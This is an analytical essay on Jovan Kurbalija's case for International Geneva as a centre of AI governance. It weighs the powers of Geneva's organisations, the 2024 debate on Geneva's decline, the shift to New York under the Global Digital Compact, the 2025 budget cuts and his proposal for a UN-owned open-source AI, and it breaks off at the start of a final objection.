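# Jovan Kurbalija on Geneva as a hub for global AI governance

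## Kurbalija, International Geneva and the organisations that deal with AI

Jovan Kurbalija, a former diplomat who directs the training and research organisation DiploFoundation (Diplo), argues that existing rules and organisations already cover much of what artificial intelligence (AI) does to people. Many of those organisations are based in Geneva, so he wants the city to be central to governing AI, provided its institutions change.

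Kurbalija uses "Geneva" to mean "International Geneva", the cluster of UN agencies, other international organisations, diplomatic missions and NGOs in and around the city. Digital Watch, a news and research service that Diplo runs, published a short version of his argument in early 2026 in an unsigned article, *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*. According to the article, existing rules on trade, human rights, intellectual property and security could deal with much of AI's impact, so long as governments and institutions put them into effect. The argument depends heavily on that condition. Whether Geneva can help to meet it depends on the powers of each organisation there, which differ a good deal.

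### Kurbalija, Diplo and their stake in Geneva

Kurbalija, who is from Serbia, has a background in international law and information technology. In 1992 he set up a unit on information technology and diplomacy at a diplomatic academy in Malta, according to Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija*. Diplo followed in 2002, founded by the governments of Malta and Switzerland. His textbook, *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, has appeared in nine languages. His worry about AI is largely about ownership. In an interview with the Geneva broadcaster Léman Bleu, summarised in Digital Watch's *Kurbalija*, he warned that a few corporations could privatise people's collective knowledge and sell it back to them, and he called for AI that communities and countries build from the bottom up.

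He has also worked inside the UN. In July 2018 the Secretary-General convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Alibaba founder Jack Ma. Kurbalija and the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill led its secretariat, and the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* lists both as Executive Director. The panel delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019. One of its three main sections covered gaps in how countries cooperate on digital matters and proposed ways to fill them, which is close to the question Kurbalija now asks about AI. Gill later became the Secretary-General's envoy on technology.

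He also heads the Geneva Internet Platform, which the Swiss authorities started in 2014 and Diplo operates. The platform briefs diplomats on digital policy, with special attention to small and developing countries, some of which cannot afford a mission in Geneva. It also hosts the Digital Watch Observatory, a website that covers more than 40 areas of digital policy, and the Geneva Digital Atlas, a map of the city's digital organisations. In 2024, the observatory published more than 3,000 updates and the platform's team held more than 60 briefings and consultations, according to DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

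Kurbalija has a stake in Geneva's role as a hub. Diplo works from the World Meteorological Organization's building in the city and has other offices in Malta, Belgrade and Washington. A former Swiss ambassador chairs its board. The Geneva Internet Platform's *About GIP* lists only the Swiss foreign ministry, the Swiss communications office and the canton of Geneva as members of the platform's steering committee. One of the platform's aims, according to ITU's *DiploFoundation & Geneva Internet Platform*, is to "strengthen Geneva's role as a digital hub". The annual report states that the platform contributes directly to Switzerland's foreign policy goals.

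The sums are modest. In 2014 Kurbalija put the Swiss contribution to the platform at less than half a million francs a year. Diplo's total income in 2024 was about €3.1 million, according to its published accounts. Other supporters include Malta, the European Union and the Ford Foundation.

Diplo also offers training in AI. Its 30 certificate courses in 2024 included one on prompting for diplomats and an "AI Apprenticeship", in which participants learn by building AI applications. The apprenticeship ran three times in 2025, once for international organisations in Geneva, according to Digital Watch's *AI apprenticeships and short courses advance online learning*. More AI diplomacy in the city would probably bring Diplo more students and commissions, which is a good reason to check Kurbalija's figures carefully but not to dismiss what he says about Geneva.

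### How digital diplomacy came to Geneva

The oldest of these organisations is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which European states founded in 1865 so that telegrams could cross borders. In 1948, soon after becoming a UN agency, it moved from Bern to Geneva to be near the UN's European office and other international bodies. The move brought telecommunications diplomacy to the city decades before the internet.

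Advocates of Geneva also mention the web. Tim Berners-Lee invented it in 1989 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the edge of the city, so that scientists around the world could share information automatically. CERN's *The birth of the Web* adds that the laboratory put the software in the public domain on 30 April 1993. This is a weaker argument about governance than it sounds, because CERN kept no authority over the web, and in 1994 Berners-Lee founded a consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to set the web's technical standards.

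The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process, mattered more. At its first summit, in Geneva in December 2003, governments could not agree on who should run the internet. ICANN, a non-profit company in California, coordinated domain names under an arrangement with the US government, and some states wanted an intergovernmental body instead. The summit referred the question to a Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG), which included Kurbalija. WGIG met four times between November 2004 and June 2005, all in Geneva.

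WGIG's lasting product was the definition of internet governance it proposed. Under that definition, governments, companies and civil society, "in their respective roles", draw up and apply common principles, rules and procedures that influence how the internet develops and how people use it. The wording helped Geneva in two ways. It put companies and civil society beside governments, an arrangement that people in the field call multistakeholder and that Switzerland has promoted ever since. It also covered the *use* of the internet as well as its technical evolution, which made online trade, privacy and copyright part of internet governance, and the organisations that deal with trade, rights and copyright are in Geneva.

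Kurbalija drew that conclusion in Genève internationale's *Interview with Jovan Kurbalija* (2014), where he described the view from the platform's attic office: the World Trade Organization for e-commerce, the Human Rights Council for privacy and the ITU for telecommunications, all within a few kilometres. He also cited a study by his own organisation that found more than 50 per cent of internet policy processes took place in Geneva.

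The number is a count of processes, so a seminar series may count as much as a treaty negotiation, and it depends on the broad definition. Geneva's role would look much smaller under a narrow definition that covers only the names, addresses and protocols that keep the network running. ICANN stayed in California. The second WSIS summit, in Tunis in 2005, left the existing arrangements in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting with no decision-making power and a small secretariat in Geneva. Kurbalija advised the Forum's chairman from 2006 to 2010.

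### What the organisations do about AI, and whom they can bind

Kurbalija's case for Geneva's role in AI governance is similar to the one for its role in internet governance, and officials in Geneva make it too. Tatiana Valovaya (2026), the head of the UN Office at Geneva, listed human rights, telecommunications, trade, intellectual property, health, science, standards and humanitarian action in *Director-General's remarks at the Dubrovnik Forum 2026*, and said that few places have such a concentration of institutions. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) also points to the ITU and the standards bodies. These institutions do cover a wide range of fields, but organisations with long agendas can have very little power, so it helps to separate four kinds of output.

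A treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. A technical standard is a voluntary specification, though a law, a contract or market pressure may leave a company little choice but to follow it. Guidance is advice, which governments and companies can ignore without legal consequences. Convening means holding meetings, which usually produce a summary or a declaration. Most of the organisations below do more than one of these things, and their binding work seldom deals with AI.

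**ITU.** The ITU allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and develops standards for telecommunications. Its Radio Regulations are a treaty that binds its member states. Its technical standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary until a country writes them into law. On AI, the ITU is best known for convening AI for Good, a year-round programme with a large annual summit in Geneva, which Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* singles out for the media attention it draws. The ITU also works with the two standards bodies described next on standards for checking whether a picture or video is authentic. These standards would also be voluntary.

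**ISO and IEC.** The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a network of 170 national standards bodies, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *Where Technology Meets Humanity*. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets standards for electrical and electronic technology. Neither belongs to the UN. Their joint committee on AI produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for organisations that build or use AI systems, published in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it must write an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, name the people responsible and review the results. It can then ask an outside auditor to certify it.

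No one has to adopt the standard, but a customer can demand the certificate in a contract, and trade law adds some pressure. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A government that writes product rules for AI may therefore have to explain why it departed from an ISO or IEC standard. This may be Geneva's best illustration of Kurbalija's thesis, because a trade agreement that wasn't written with AI in mind gives some legal force to a voluntary standard.

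**WTO.** The World Trade Organization administers agreements on goods, services and intellectual property that bind all its members, and a government can bring a complaint against another before a panel. Enforcement has weakened since December 2019, when the appeals body became unable to hear new cases because the United States had blocked appointments to it. A government that loses before a panel can now stall the outcome by appealing. The WTO's AI work so far is mostly research, which does not oblige members to act. Its *World Trade Report* for 2025 estimated that AI could raise the value of world trade by more than a third by 2040.

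**WIPO.** The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency with 193 member states, runs international registration systems for patents and trademarks. It also administers treaties that bind the states party to them, including two "Internet Treaties" which make clear that copyright applies online. Its work on AI includes a forum usually held twice a year, the WIPO Conversation on intellectual property and frontier technologies, and a collection of national laws and strategies, as the Geneva Internet Platform's *World Intellectual Property Organization* describes. Publishers and AI companies disagree about whether a developer may train a model on protected works without permission. National courts and legislatures decide that question, though WIPO's members discuss it.

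WIPO has had one unusual success in enforcing rules. It helped design the procedure that lets trademark owners recover domain names registered in bad faith, and its arbitration centre hears many of the cases. The procedure needs no treaty because everyone who registers such a name accepts it by contract. Nobody has yet built an equivalent for AI, but the precedent shows that a Geneva agency can bind private parties if they depend on another company for access.

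The **World Health Organization (WHO)** directs and coordinates international health work. Its International Health Regulations bind states, chiefly on detecting and reporting outbreaks. The WHO and the ITU set up a focus group on AI for diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. After the group finished in 2023, the two organisations and WIPO replaced it with a Global Initiative on AI for Health. In January 2024 the WHO issued guidance on large multimodal models, which take in text, images and other data, with more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and health services. These recommendations are only advice unless national regulators copy them into their own rules for medical software.

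In the International Labour Organization (ILO), representatives of employers and workers vote alongside governments. Its conventions bind the states that ratify them. In 2025 the ILO published an index of how far generative AI could take over the tasks in each occupation, and found that one worker in four has a job with some exposure. The index gives policymakers evidence but creates no duties. But states that have ratified the ILO's 1958 convention on discrimination must pursue a policy of equal treatment in hiring, whether a manager or an AI program sorts the applications.

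The Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (**OHCHR**) promotes human rights under a mandate from the UN General Assembly. It serves as secretariat to the Human Rights Council and to the ten expert committees that monitor the core human rights treaties. The treaties bind the states that have joined them, but the committees' comments and the Council's resolutions carry authority without compelling governments to act. According to the Geneva Internet Platform's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the High Commissioner called in September 2021 for a ban on AI applications that are incompatible with human rights law, and for a moratorium on the sale and use of systems that pose serious risks until safeguards exist. States were not obliged to respond. The office's B-Tech project now works with technology companies on generative AI, using non-binding UN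 principles on business and human rights.

**ICRC.** The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private Swiss association. The Geneva Conventions, which every state has ratified, give it a formal role in protecting the victims of war. A 1977 protocol to the Conventions, which many states have joined but the United States has not, requires its parties to check whether new weapons, including those guided by AI, would break international law. The ICRC considers the present rules insufficient but cannot pass new ones itself. In 2021 it recommended that states adopt binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict all others.

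Singh (2025), who interviewed people in the field and mapped the institutions, judges them more harshly than Kurbalija does. She argues that multilateral institutions, above all the UN, mainly bring parties together and offer ethical guidance, and that they lack the technical capacity and political coherence to govern AI comprehensively. This is too sweeping if it means that no binding rule in Geneva touches AI, since the ILO's discrimination convention and the weapons review both do. But those rules work through governments and apply to what people do with a system, such as hiring staff, treating a patient or firing a weapon. None of the treaties described here requires a company to test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) before releasing it.

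## The case he made in 2023 and 2024, and the growing role of New York

On 30 November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Kurbalija asked in an opinion piece for Geneva Solutions, a news site about the city's international organisations, whether Geneva could help to reconcile technology and ethics. Jefford (2023), the site's editor-in-chief, summarised his answer in that day's newsletter: people should not overlook compromise as a diplomatic tool, and Geneva should champion it.

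The ethical part of his case rests largely on local history. In *Digital governance in International Geneva in 2023*, Kurbalija and Borg Psaila (2023) credited Voltaire and Rousseau with giving the city a tradition of respect for human life, dignity and creativity, and called for a new social contract for the digital age. Rousseau's link to the city has little bearing on whether the WTO can settle a dispute about AI. More usefully, they observed that "e-commerce" was becoming plain commerce and "e-health" plain health, so the WHO, the WTO and the ICRC would increasingly handle digital questions as part of their ordinary work, even when no agenda mentioned them.

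Kurbalija thought Geneva had the experience to lead on AI but was "somewhat lagging behind", with Britain and France moving faster, according to Digital Watch's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024 report* (2024), an AI-generated account of an event that January. The account attributes much the same worry to the journalist Richard Werly, so it isn't certain who raised it first.

### The argument of July 2024

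That summer Grégoire Barbey, a journalist at the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps*, reported that NGOs in Geneva feared for the city's place in digital governance. His article led to a public debate on 10 July, *Is Switzerland losing its status as a leader in digital governance?* (Geneva Press Club, 2024). Kurbalija and Barbey took part, along with Francesca Bosco of the CyberPeace Institute, which helps NGOs defend against cyberattacks, and Thomas Schneider, who runs international relations at the Swiss communications office. Diplo's own AI system produced the transcript that Digital Watch (2024) published, which carries a warning about its accuracy. Its exact wording deserves little weight, since it contains errors such as "charge EPT" for ChatGPT.

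Jefford, who chaired, asked Kurbalija to define digital governance. He replied that there was no such thing, and no AI governance either. He argued that everything that matters for governance, including AI, runs over TCP/IP, the protocols that split data into packets, address them and reassemble them at the other end. In his view, it is all internet governance, whatever prefix people use. He seems to have made an exception for discussions of algorithms, though the transcript is unclear at that point. He used a mobile phone as an example, saying that governance covers how companies make it, what passes over it and how its use affects society.

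The inference from TCP/IP doesn't work, because the protocols carry a bank transfer, a film and a chatbot's answer in the same way, and sharing them doesn't settle who should govern any of the three. By the same reasoning, banking supervision would be internet governance because banks send payments online. Some AI also needs no internet connection. A drone can select a target with onboard software, and according to the account of the January event, Kurbalija himself had pointed out that some large language models now run on notebook computers. A requirement to test a frontier model before release would apply to a system that is still on the company's own machines. If he did mean to leave algorithms aside, he left out much of what people who discuss AI governance want to govern.

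The weaker claim Kurbalija and Borg Psaila had made in 2023, about how much existing organisations already handle, still stands. It may well be right, and it does not depend on the argument about TCP/IP. Schneider responded politely to the longer version, saying it was nice how Kurbalija simplified things, but it was not so simple.

Kurbalija's practical test is whether a citizen, company or country with a problem involving child safety, online trade or AI has someone to call. He had used an earlier version in November 2022, when the programme in Digital Watch's *Diplo Week in Geneva* included a session on whether victims of a cyberattack had a single number to ring, as they do in a physical emergency. By 2024 he had extended the question to digital policy in general. He said that even in Switzerland, where he had tried it, there were few numbers to call, and that at the international level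 nobody was answering.

The test is useful because it judges institutions by how they help someone in trouble, not by how many meetings they hold. But it is awkward for Geneva, because most of the organisations there deal with governments. A health ministry can get advice on medical AI from the WHO, but a parent worried about a chatbot would get little help from the ITU. One exception is WIPO's arbitration centre, where a trademark owner can bring a case over a stolen domain name.

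### The Geneva Digital Atlas

As evidence that Geneva matters, Kurbalija cited the Geneva Digital Atlas, a book of about 600 pages that lists the city's working groups, committees and standards bodies dealing with digital issues. Diplo and the Geneva Internet Platform launched it in November 2020 and released a second edition two years later. According to Digital Watch's *Geneva Digital Atlas*, the book describes the activities, legal instruments and events of 46 organisations in detail. It sorts them by the same policy areas as the Digital Watch Observatory, which are based on a classification Kurbalija devised in 1997.

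The Atlas is a good directory. It makes a plausible case that someone in Geneva works on almost any digital problem a government might have, which helps a diplomat from a small mission who needs to know where to go. It has the same weakness as proof of influence as Kurbalija's 2014 count of internet policy processes, and a map of one city cannot show how that city compares with New York or Brussels. The entries date from February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, so the audience in July 2024 could learn very little from them about how Geneva had responded to generative AI.

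The Atlas's page count has also been used as evidence elsewhere. In an August 2023 newspaper article, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2023) told readers that they had only to leaf through the Atlas to see how important Geneva was in digital governance. The ministry's view is hardly independent, since it sits on the steering committee of the platform that helped to produce the book.

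### How often Geneva's organisations link to one another

Kurbalija also presented evidence against Geneva from his own organisation, Diplo, which had collected the links on the websites of Geneva institutions and counted how many led to other Geneva institutions. He called the result an X-ray of the city. The transcript gives the total as both 120 million and 122 million links, and the share as a string of zeros followed by 0.48 per cent. The published figures, in Digital Watch's *Table of interconnections of Geneva's websites*, are 466,169 out of 94,939,472 links on 44 websites, or 0.49 per cent.

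| Website | Links counted | Share leading to Geneva websites |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Internet Platform | 36,743 | 63.66% |
| CyberPeace Institute | 1,943 | 6.02% |
| ITU | 793,065 | 4.50% |
| WHO | 6,951,380 | 0.64% |
| WTO | 2,395,878 | 0.50% |
| WIPO | 25,713,488 | 0.02% |
| All 44 websites | 94,939,472 | 0.49% |

The total reflects a few very large websites more than Geneva as a whole. WIPO, the University of Geneva and the ILO account for 73 per cent of all the links counted, probably because large databases and archives generate millions of links between their own pages. Without those three, the share of links going to Geneva institutions triples to 1.5 per cent. On the median website, the share is about 2.6 per cent. Diplo's sites rank first, second and sixth, which may partly reflect links from one Diplo site to another.

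Nobody knows what a healthy figure would be, although even 2.6 per cent sounds low. Diplo published no comparison with New York or Brussels, and Kurbalija agreed that it would make no sense to force the WHO to link to the WTO. His stronger complaint was about missed chances that a raw count can't identify, such as a WTO page on trade and health that leaves out a relevant WHO study. Digital Watch's *Online interlinkages in International Geneva* uses links as a proxy for how far institutions work in isolation, but warns that organisations also refer to one another and collaborate in other ways. For example, the table would hardly reflect the joint work of the WHO, the ITU and WIPO on AI for health.

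In the debate, Kurbalija claimed more than this evidence supports. He said the X-ray showed that there was no cooperation, then softened this by calling it indicative. Schneider agreed that the institutions should refer to one another more, but cited the AI for Good summit, which the ITU runs with more than 40 UN bodies, as cooperation that works. The link count is reasonable evidence that Geneva's organisations seldom send their online readers to each other. Finding out whether their staff work together would take interviews or a study of joint projects.

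### Money, coordination and missing voices

The other speakers explained Geneva's troubles differently. Barbey attributed them mostly to money. He said donors were becoming scarcer and more demanding, the federal budget was under pressure, and Geneva was expensive. The Internet Society, a large international non-profit that promotes the internet's development, had decided to close its Geneva office and spend the money on its work instead. Barbey thought the closure was minor in itself but a symptom of the wider problem. He also thought Swiss policy lacked coherence, because the foreign ministry had hired another association for a pilot project on the cybersecurity of organisations in Geneva, although the CyberPeace Institute, which specialised in such work, was already in the city.

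Bosco disagreed about the money. She said considerable resources were going into Geneva, but through separate and often opportunistic projects with little long-term planning. She gave a better example from The Hague, a rival city, where the municipality had brought her institute together with local and international partners to protect the NGOs registered at a shared centre. Her institute had needed almost four years to establish itself in Geneva, and she pointed out that many organisations cannot spare the time that collaboration takes.

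Schneider, a Swiss official, was the most relaxed of the four. He said the Internet Society might have left for simple reasons, such as people working from home, and that ICANN's next chief executive would be based in Geneva, unlike his predecessors in Los Angeles. He doubted that living near the UN in Geneva cost much more than living near the equivalent offices in New York or Paris. But he accepted that competition had grown. Dutch cities, New York and the Gulf states all wanted a role, and the Gulf states had far more money. Switzerland had first asked its parliament for 10 million francs to host the 2003 WSIS summit and ended up needing more than 20 million, and a small country cannot spend that much every year. He thought Geneva's advantage was that so much already existed there that adding something new cost less than elsewhere.

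Kurbalija argued that Geneva, which wants to be a global hub, should give top priority to NGOs, universities and research groups from countries such as Indonesia, India, South Africa and Brazil, which fly in for a meeting and then fly home. He was not much worried about the Internet Society, which he described as partly a lobbying organisation from the Global North, because he thought groups like that would find the money to come back. Governments from the Global South have seats in UN negotiations, but he said the South had no voice in the organisations around the UN, where people shape decisions from day to day.

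This is his most persuasive point in the debate, though he did not say who would pay. An NGO in Jakarta faces the same rents as the Internet Society with much less money, so Barbey's problem and Kurbalija's are closely connected. Bosco added that presence alone would not be enough. Civil society already gets plenty of consultations, and she wanted it to help design policies from the start.

Shoemaker and Teleki (2024), replying to Barbey's article that August, also wanted a Geneva oriented towards the Global South. Unlike Barbey, they attributed its decline to the United States, the EU and China each writing their own digital rules, to which other countries had to adapt. In October 2023, for instance, the United States had abandoned long-held positions in the WTO's talks on digital trade to leave room for regulation at home. Linking Geneva websites would not have prevented that. Shoemaker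 and Teleki proposed that Geneva map the organisations involved, find the gaps and help countries build the expertise to write their own rules. The Atlas already does much of the mapping. Helping countries with their own rules would take longer and cost more, but it would give Southern governments a practical reason to use Geneva.

### The Global Digital Compact and New York

At the time of the panel, UN member states were in New York negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that covers AI. An audience member who had worked at the UN asked whether the debate was moving from Geneva to New York.

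Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* traces the Compact partly to the 2019 report of the panel whose secretariat Kurbalija had led with Amandeep Singh Gill. The Secretary-General proposed the Compact in 2021. From October 2022, the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden to the UN in New York led the process, and Zambia's ambassador later replaced Rwanda's. The ambassadors took written contributions, held eight thematic sessions in 2023 and published a first draft in April 2024. The draft proposed an international scientific panel on AI, an annual global dialogue on AI governance and a new digital office in the UN Secretariat, with a liaison presence in Geneva.

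DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to July 2024* (2024), by the organisation that runs Germany's .de domain, describes three revisions of the Compact. The two ambassadors sent out the third on 12 July, two days after the debate in Geneva, under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a state objects by a deadline. More than ten states objected, including the United States, EU members and Russia, as did the G77 (a coalition of developing countries) and China. After further talks, the General Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024.

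Critics of New York's role complained about who wrote the text and how little time others had to speak. According to DENIC, the office of Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, drafted it on behalf of the two ambassadors. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global digital governance after the UN Summit of the Future* (2024) reports that many participants in the Internet Governance Forum, including some governments, thought New York had controlled the drafting tightly. In consultations, NGOs, companies and engineers could speak for two minutes each. Komaitis (2024), in *A brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact*, recalls that the organisers ended one consultation early while people were still waiting to speak.

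Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, thinks this is how New York normally works. UN bodies in Geneva generally accept written submissions and statements from civil society. In New York, he argues, speaking slots are hard to get, diplomats are harder to reach, and NGOs need a member state as a partner to hold an event. He and DENIC both belong to the internet governance community, which stood to lose influence, so some of their annoyance is predictable. But both report the two-minute limit, and the difference in access is a real argument for Geneva.

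"Control" overstates New York's power, though. Gill's office did the drafting, but governments rejected its third revision, and earlier they had declined to support a Digital Cooperation Forum that the Secretary-General wanted. Kurbalija's argument also tends to leave out New York's advantages. Every UN member has a mission there, while some small states cannot afford one in Geneva. A small island state may therefore find it easier to take part in New York, even though a Brazilian NGO will probably get a better hearing in Geneva. Despite its doubts about centralisation, the Böll Foundation credits the Compact with bringing developing countries into a conversation on AI that North American and European initiatives had dominated.

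Geneva's agencies worried most about the new office. DENIC reports fears of a "new empire" in New York that would weaken the ITU, the WTO and others. In April 2024, the UN commission that follows up WSIS met in Geneva and called for the negotiations on the summit's twenty-year review to take place there. The General Assembly approved the office in December 2024, and Gill became its head in January 2025, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Backgrounder WSIS and the UN institutional landscape* (2025). Agencies in Geneva and Paris were very concerned about losing control of digital policy, and some observers thought they were finally cooperating better as they lobbied to protect WSIS.

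Answering the question from the audience, Schneider said New York naturally wanted to discuss digital technology because it now affects security and the whole economy. He attributed the interest partly to a Secretary-General who was near the end of his term and wanted to leave a legacy. But he did not believe that New York could get things done on the ground. He was right that the specialised agencies, many of them in Geneva, do most of the practical work, but he did not address the power to decide which institutions exist. In the Compact, governments committed to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, neither of which Geneva's agencies had created.

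Kurbalija did not answer the question. He reached for the microphone when it was asked, but Schneider spoke first, and when Kurbalija next spoke he talked about the AI systems that the UN should own. He does not appear to have directly addressed the shift to New York elsewhere in 2023 or 2024, although Diplo announced in *Global digital governance* (2024) a dialogue among diplomats on Geneva's role, which it organised while the Compact was being negotiated. His telephone test would probably lead him to agree with Schneider, since an agreement reached in New York does not help the caller until somebody acts on it. His concern for the Global South is harder to reconcile with a preference for Geneva, at least for governments that have no mission there.

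## His 2025 proposals for reforming Geneva during the budget crisis

The money problems that Barbey had described in 2024 became far worse the next year. Early in 2025 the United States, for decades the largest donor to many of Geneva's organisations, cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes, and several European governments also cut back. In March the International Organization for Migration said it would cut its headquarters staff by about a fifth. The UN refugee agency said in June that it was cutting about 3,500 posts. The WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21 per cent below the original proposal, and by November the WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its workforce by mid-2026. Also in November, the ICRC announced that it would cut about 2,900 jobs and spend 1.8 billion francs in 2026, 17 per cent less than in 2025. The UN Secretariat told its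 departments in Geneva and New York to list functions that could move to cheaper cities.

Most of these figures count staff worldwide, so they overstate the losses in Geneva. They are also for announced cuts, and much of the reduction was planned for 2026. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

The Swiss government responded by approving 269 million francs to stabilise and strengthen International Geneva, a deputy state secretary at the foreign ministry said at the opening of the AI for Good summit on 8 July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025). He wanted the city to develop and launch practical technology as well as set norms. The sum is generous for a host country but small beside the losses, since the ICRC's budget alone fell by about 370 million francs in a single year. It could help organisations stay in Geneva but not pay for all the work they were giving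 up.

### "Don't waste the crisis"

In an April 2025 blog post called "Don't waste the crisis", Kurbalija argued that Geneva should respond by using AI to change how its institutions work. He had given the main reason at the Geneva Press Club the previous summer, when he said that Geneva's core product is text, with diplomats reporting to their capitals, NGOs to their superiors and to UN bodies, and journalists to the public. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Session 1* (2024), he even says that this activity is largely gone because AI can do it. He compared helping Geneva carry on as before to a plan in New York to put nappies on carriage horses just before the car arrived.

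Barbey objected that people were treating the disappearance of certain work as obvious. In his view, societies should decide whether they want that future, and digital governance exists partly to let them do so. Kurbalija's claim is also much stronger for records, such as meeting summaries, than for texts that make commitments, such as resolutions. AI can summarise a meeting well enough to save diplomats time, but a resolution is valuable because governments have agreed to it, and they often reach agreement by arguing over the draft.

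In the post, Kurbalija proposed retraining Geneva's workforce, modernising its organisations and preserving their large but scattered store of knowledge, according to Digital Watch's *AI could be Geneva’s lifeline in times of crisis*. He wanted the change to come from below, through apprenticeships, short online lessons and "sandboxes" for trying out AI tools safely. He thought AI could cut paperwork for NGOs and allow organisations to remove layers of management. He also defended a "right to imperfection" in a world that tries to optimise everything, and called for a Geneva AI Fund to pay for apprenticeships, ethical projects and local initiatives. Diplo, which already sells an AI apprenticeship, would be an obvious candidate for its grants.

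At a Diplo event described in Digital Watch's *Demystifying AI*, Kurbalija said that setting up a basic AI tool takes minutes, but fitting AI into an institution's daily work can take a year or more. Many of the cuts came faster than that. An organisation that dismisses experienced staff before recording what they know loses the material its AI system would need, and a manager under pressure to save money may use the software to justify the dismissals. Preserving knowledge was therefore the most urgent of his proposals, and it depended on staff the organisations were about to lose.

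### Translators and interpreters

In a follow-up post, Kurbalija applied the argument to Geneva's translators and interpreters. The city has more than a thousand of them, and tools such as ChatGPT had begun to do part of their work. He argued that AI recognises patterns in language but often misses meaning, nuance and cultural context, which linguists can supply. According to Digital Watch's *Linguists find new purpose in the age of AI*, he advised them to learn to use the tools, specialise where human judgement matters most, such as law and diplomacy, and work with developers, including on languages with little training data. He expected a renaissance of the profession.

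Geneva's organisations were already using such tools. The translation program DeepL was in wide use, and WIPO had its own AI speech-to-text service, which ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* lists among the UN's AI projects. Participants in the Diplo event complained that AI struggled with accents, acronyms and institutional jargon. Diplo's own transcripts support their complaint. The 2024 transcript renders Kurbalija's word "pampers" (nappies) as "horse pumpers", and the July 2025 transcript attributes the Swiss official's speech to the economics minister, although the speaker begins by saying that the minister could not come.

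Errors like these should become rarer as the models improve, so taking responsibility for the wording is a better basis for a career than correcting them. After the 1967 war in the Middle East, the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in the conflict. The French version, "des territoires occupés", can mean all of those territories, and diplomats have argued about the difference ever since. An AI system could point out a discrepancy like that, but governments would still want a person to answer for the wording.

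That probably protects some jobs without producing a renaissance. Translators can get through more pages by checking machine drafts than by translating from scratch, so an organisation with a fixed amount of text needs fewer of them. Work on neglected languages is worthwhile, but the agencies that might pay for it were cutting their budgets.

### An AI system owned by the UN

Kurbalija's most ambitious proposal predates the budget crisis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, UN meetings moved to commercial platforms such as Zoom and Webex, which delegates from a few countries could not use because of sanctions. The UN found a workaround, but the episode led Kurbalija and his colleagues to suggest an open-source platform for its meetings. By July 2024 he thought AI had made the problem more serious, because an AI system that advises on a report or policy proposal influences the substance of the UN's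 work, while a video platform only transmits what delegates say.

Kurbalija proposed that the UN have its own transparent, open-source AI. Member states have long given the UN sculptures, paintings, buildings and conference rooms, and he wanted them to donate the parts of an AI system too. These would include large language models, systems that look up documents before they answer, and knowledge graphs, which map facts and the links between them, for instance on humanitarian issues. He warned that if the UN relied on Alibaba, Microsoft or Google instead, its staff would "think through the brain of one company, of one country". He called this an existential risk for the UN because it would undermine its impartiality.

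A few Gulf states showed interest in his proposals, but otherwise, Kurbalija said, "nobody clicked". He was shocked and wanted Switzerland to take the lead. He also mentioned a possible initiative in the General Assembly.

In March 2025 the UN's technology office told staff that Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, was the only free chatbot they could use for daily work. The United Nations' *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* (2025) promised that data would stay within the UN's own Microsoft environment and would not be used to train the underlying models. This protects confidentiality but does not answer Kurbalija's objection, which concerns the system's advice as well as the data staff enter. The office added that it was working on further options, including open-source models.

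Other projects have come closer to his idea. Switzerland had Diplo train an AI system on the work of the UN Security Council and produce reports on ten Council meetings, according to A Plus for Peace, the website of Switzerland's campaign for a Council seat. In July 2025 Swiss researchers presented a multilingual language model of the kind a state could donate. It has since been released as Apertus, and Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes it as the largest truly open-source language model. At the UN's Open Source Week in 2026, the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed a shared model to which countries would contribute numerical parameters while keeping their cultural data private, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *United Nations Open Source X AI Week* (2026). At a roundtable held alongside the event, Morocco argued that foreign models make African and Arab states more dependent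 on others, according to the United Nations' *High-Level Strategic Roundtable on Open-Source AI Models* (2026). Kurbalija's worry had become more common, but none of these projects gives the UN a system of its own.

Cost is one likely reason. A donated painting needs little more than wall space, but a donated model needs computers to run on and engineers to secure, test and replace it. The United Nations' *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report* similarly notes that open AI depends on training data, computing power and continuing oversight as well as published code. Commercial AI isn't free either, since UN departments must pay for each user of the fuller version of Copilot. A participant in Diplo's event thought an in-house model would better protect sensitive data. The discussion's conclusion was that building one would be cheap and technically easy, but that committees, approvals and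 consultants' reports could stall it.

Quality is harder to judge. Kurbalija argued that large models were reaching diminishing returns and that well-organised data now mattered more. Diplo had annotated half a million UN documents for its own tools. His claim about diminishing returns now looks wrong, because the leading general-purpose models have kept improving quickly. Good data would still help a less capable model find the right resolution or use the right acronym. For harder analysis, staff with access to a better model would probably use it, even if the rules forbade it.

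The objection I find hardest to answer on Kurbalija's behalf concerns the donors.

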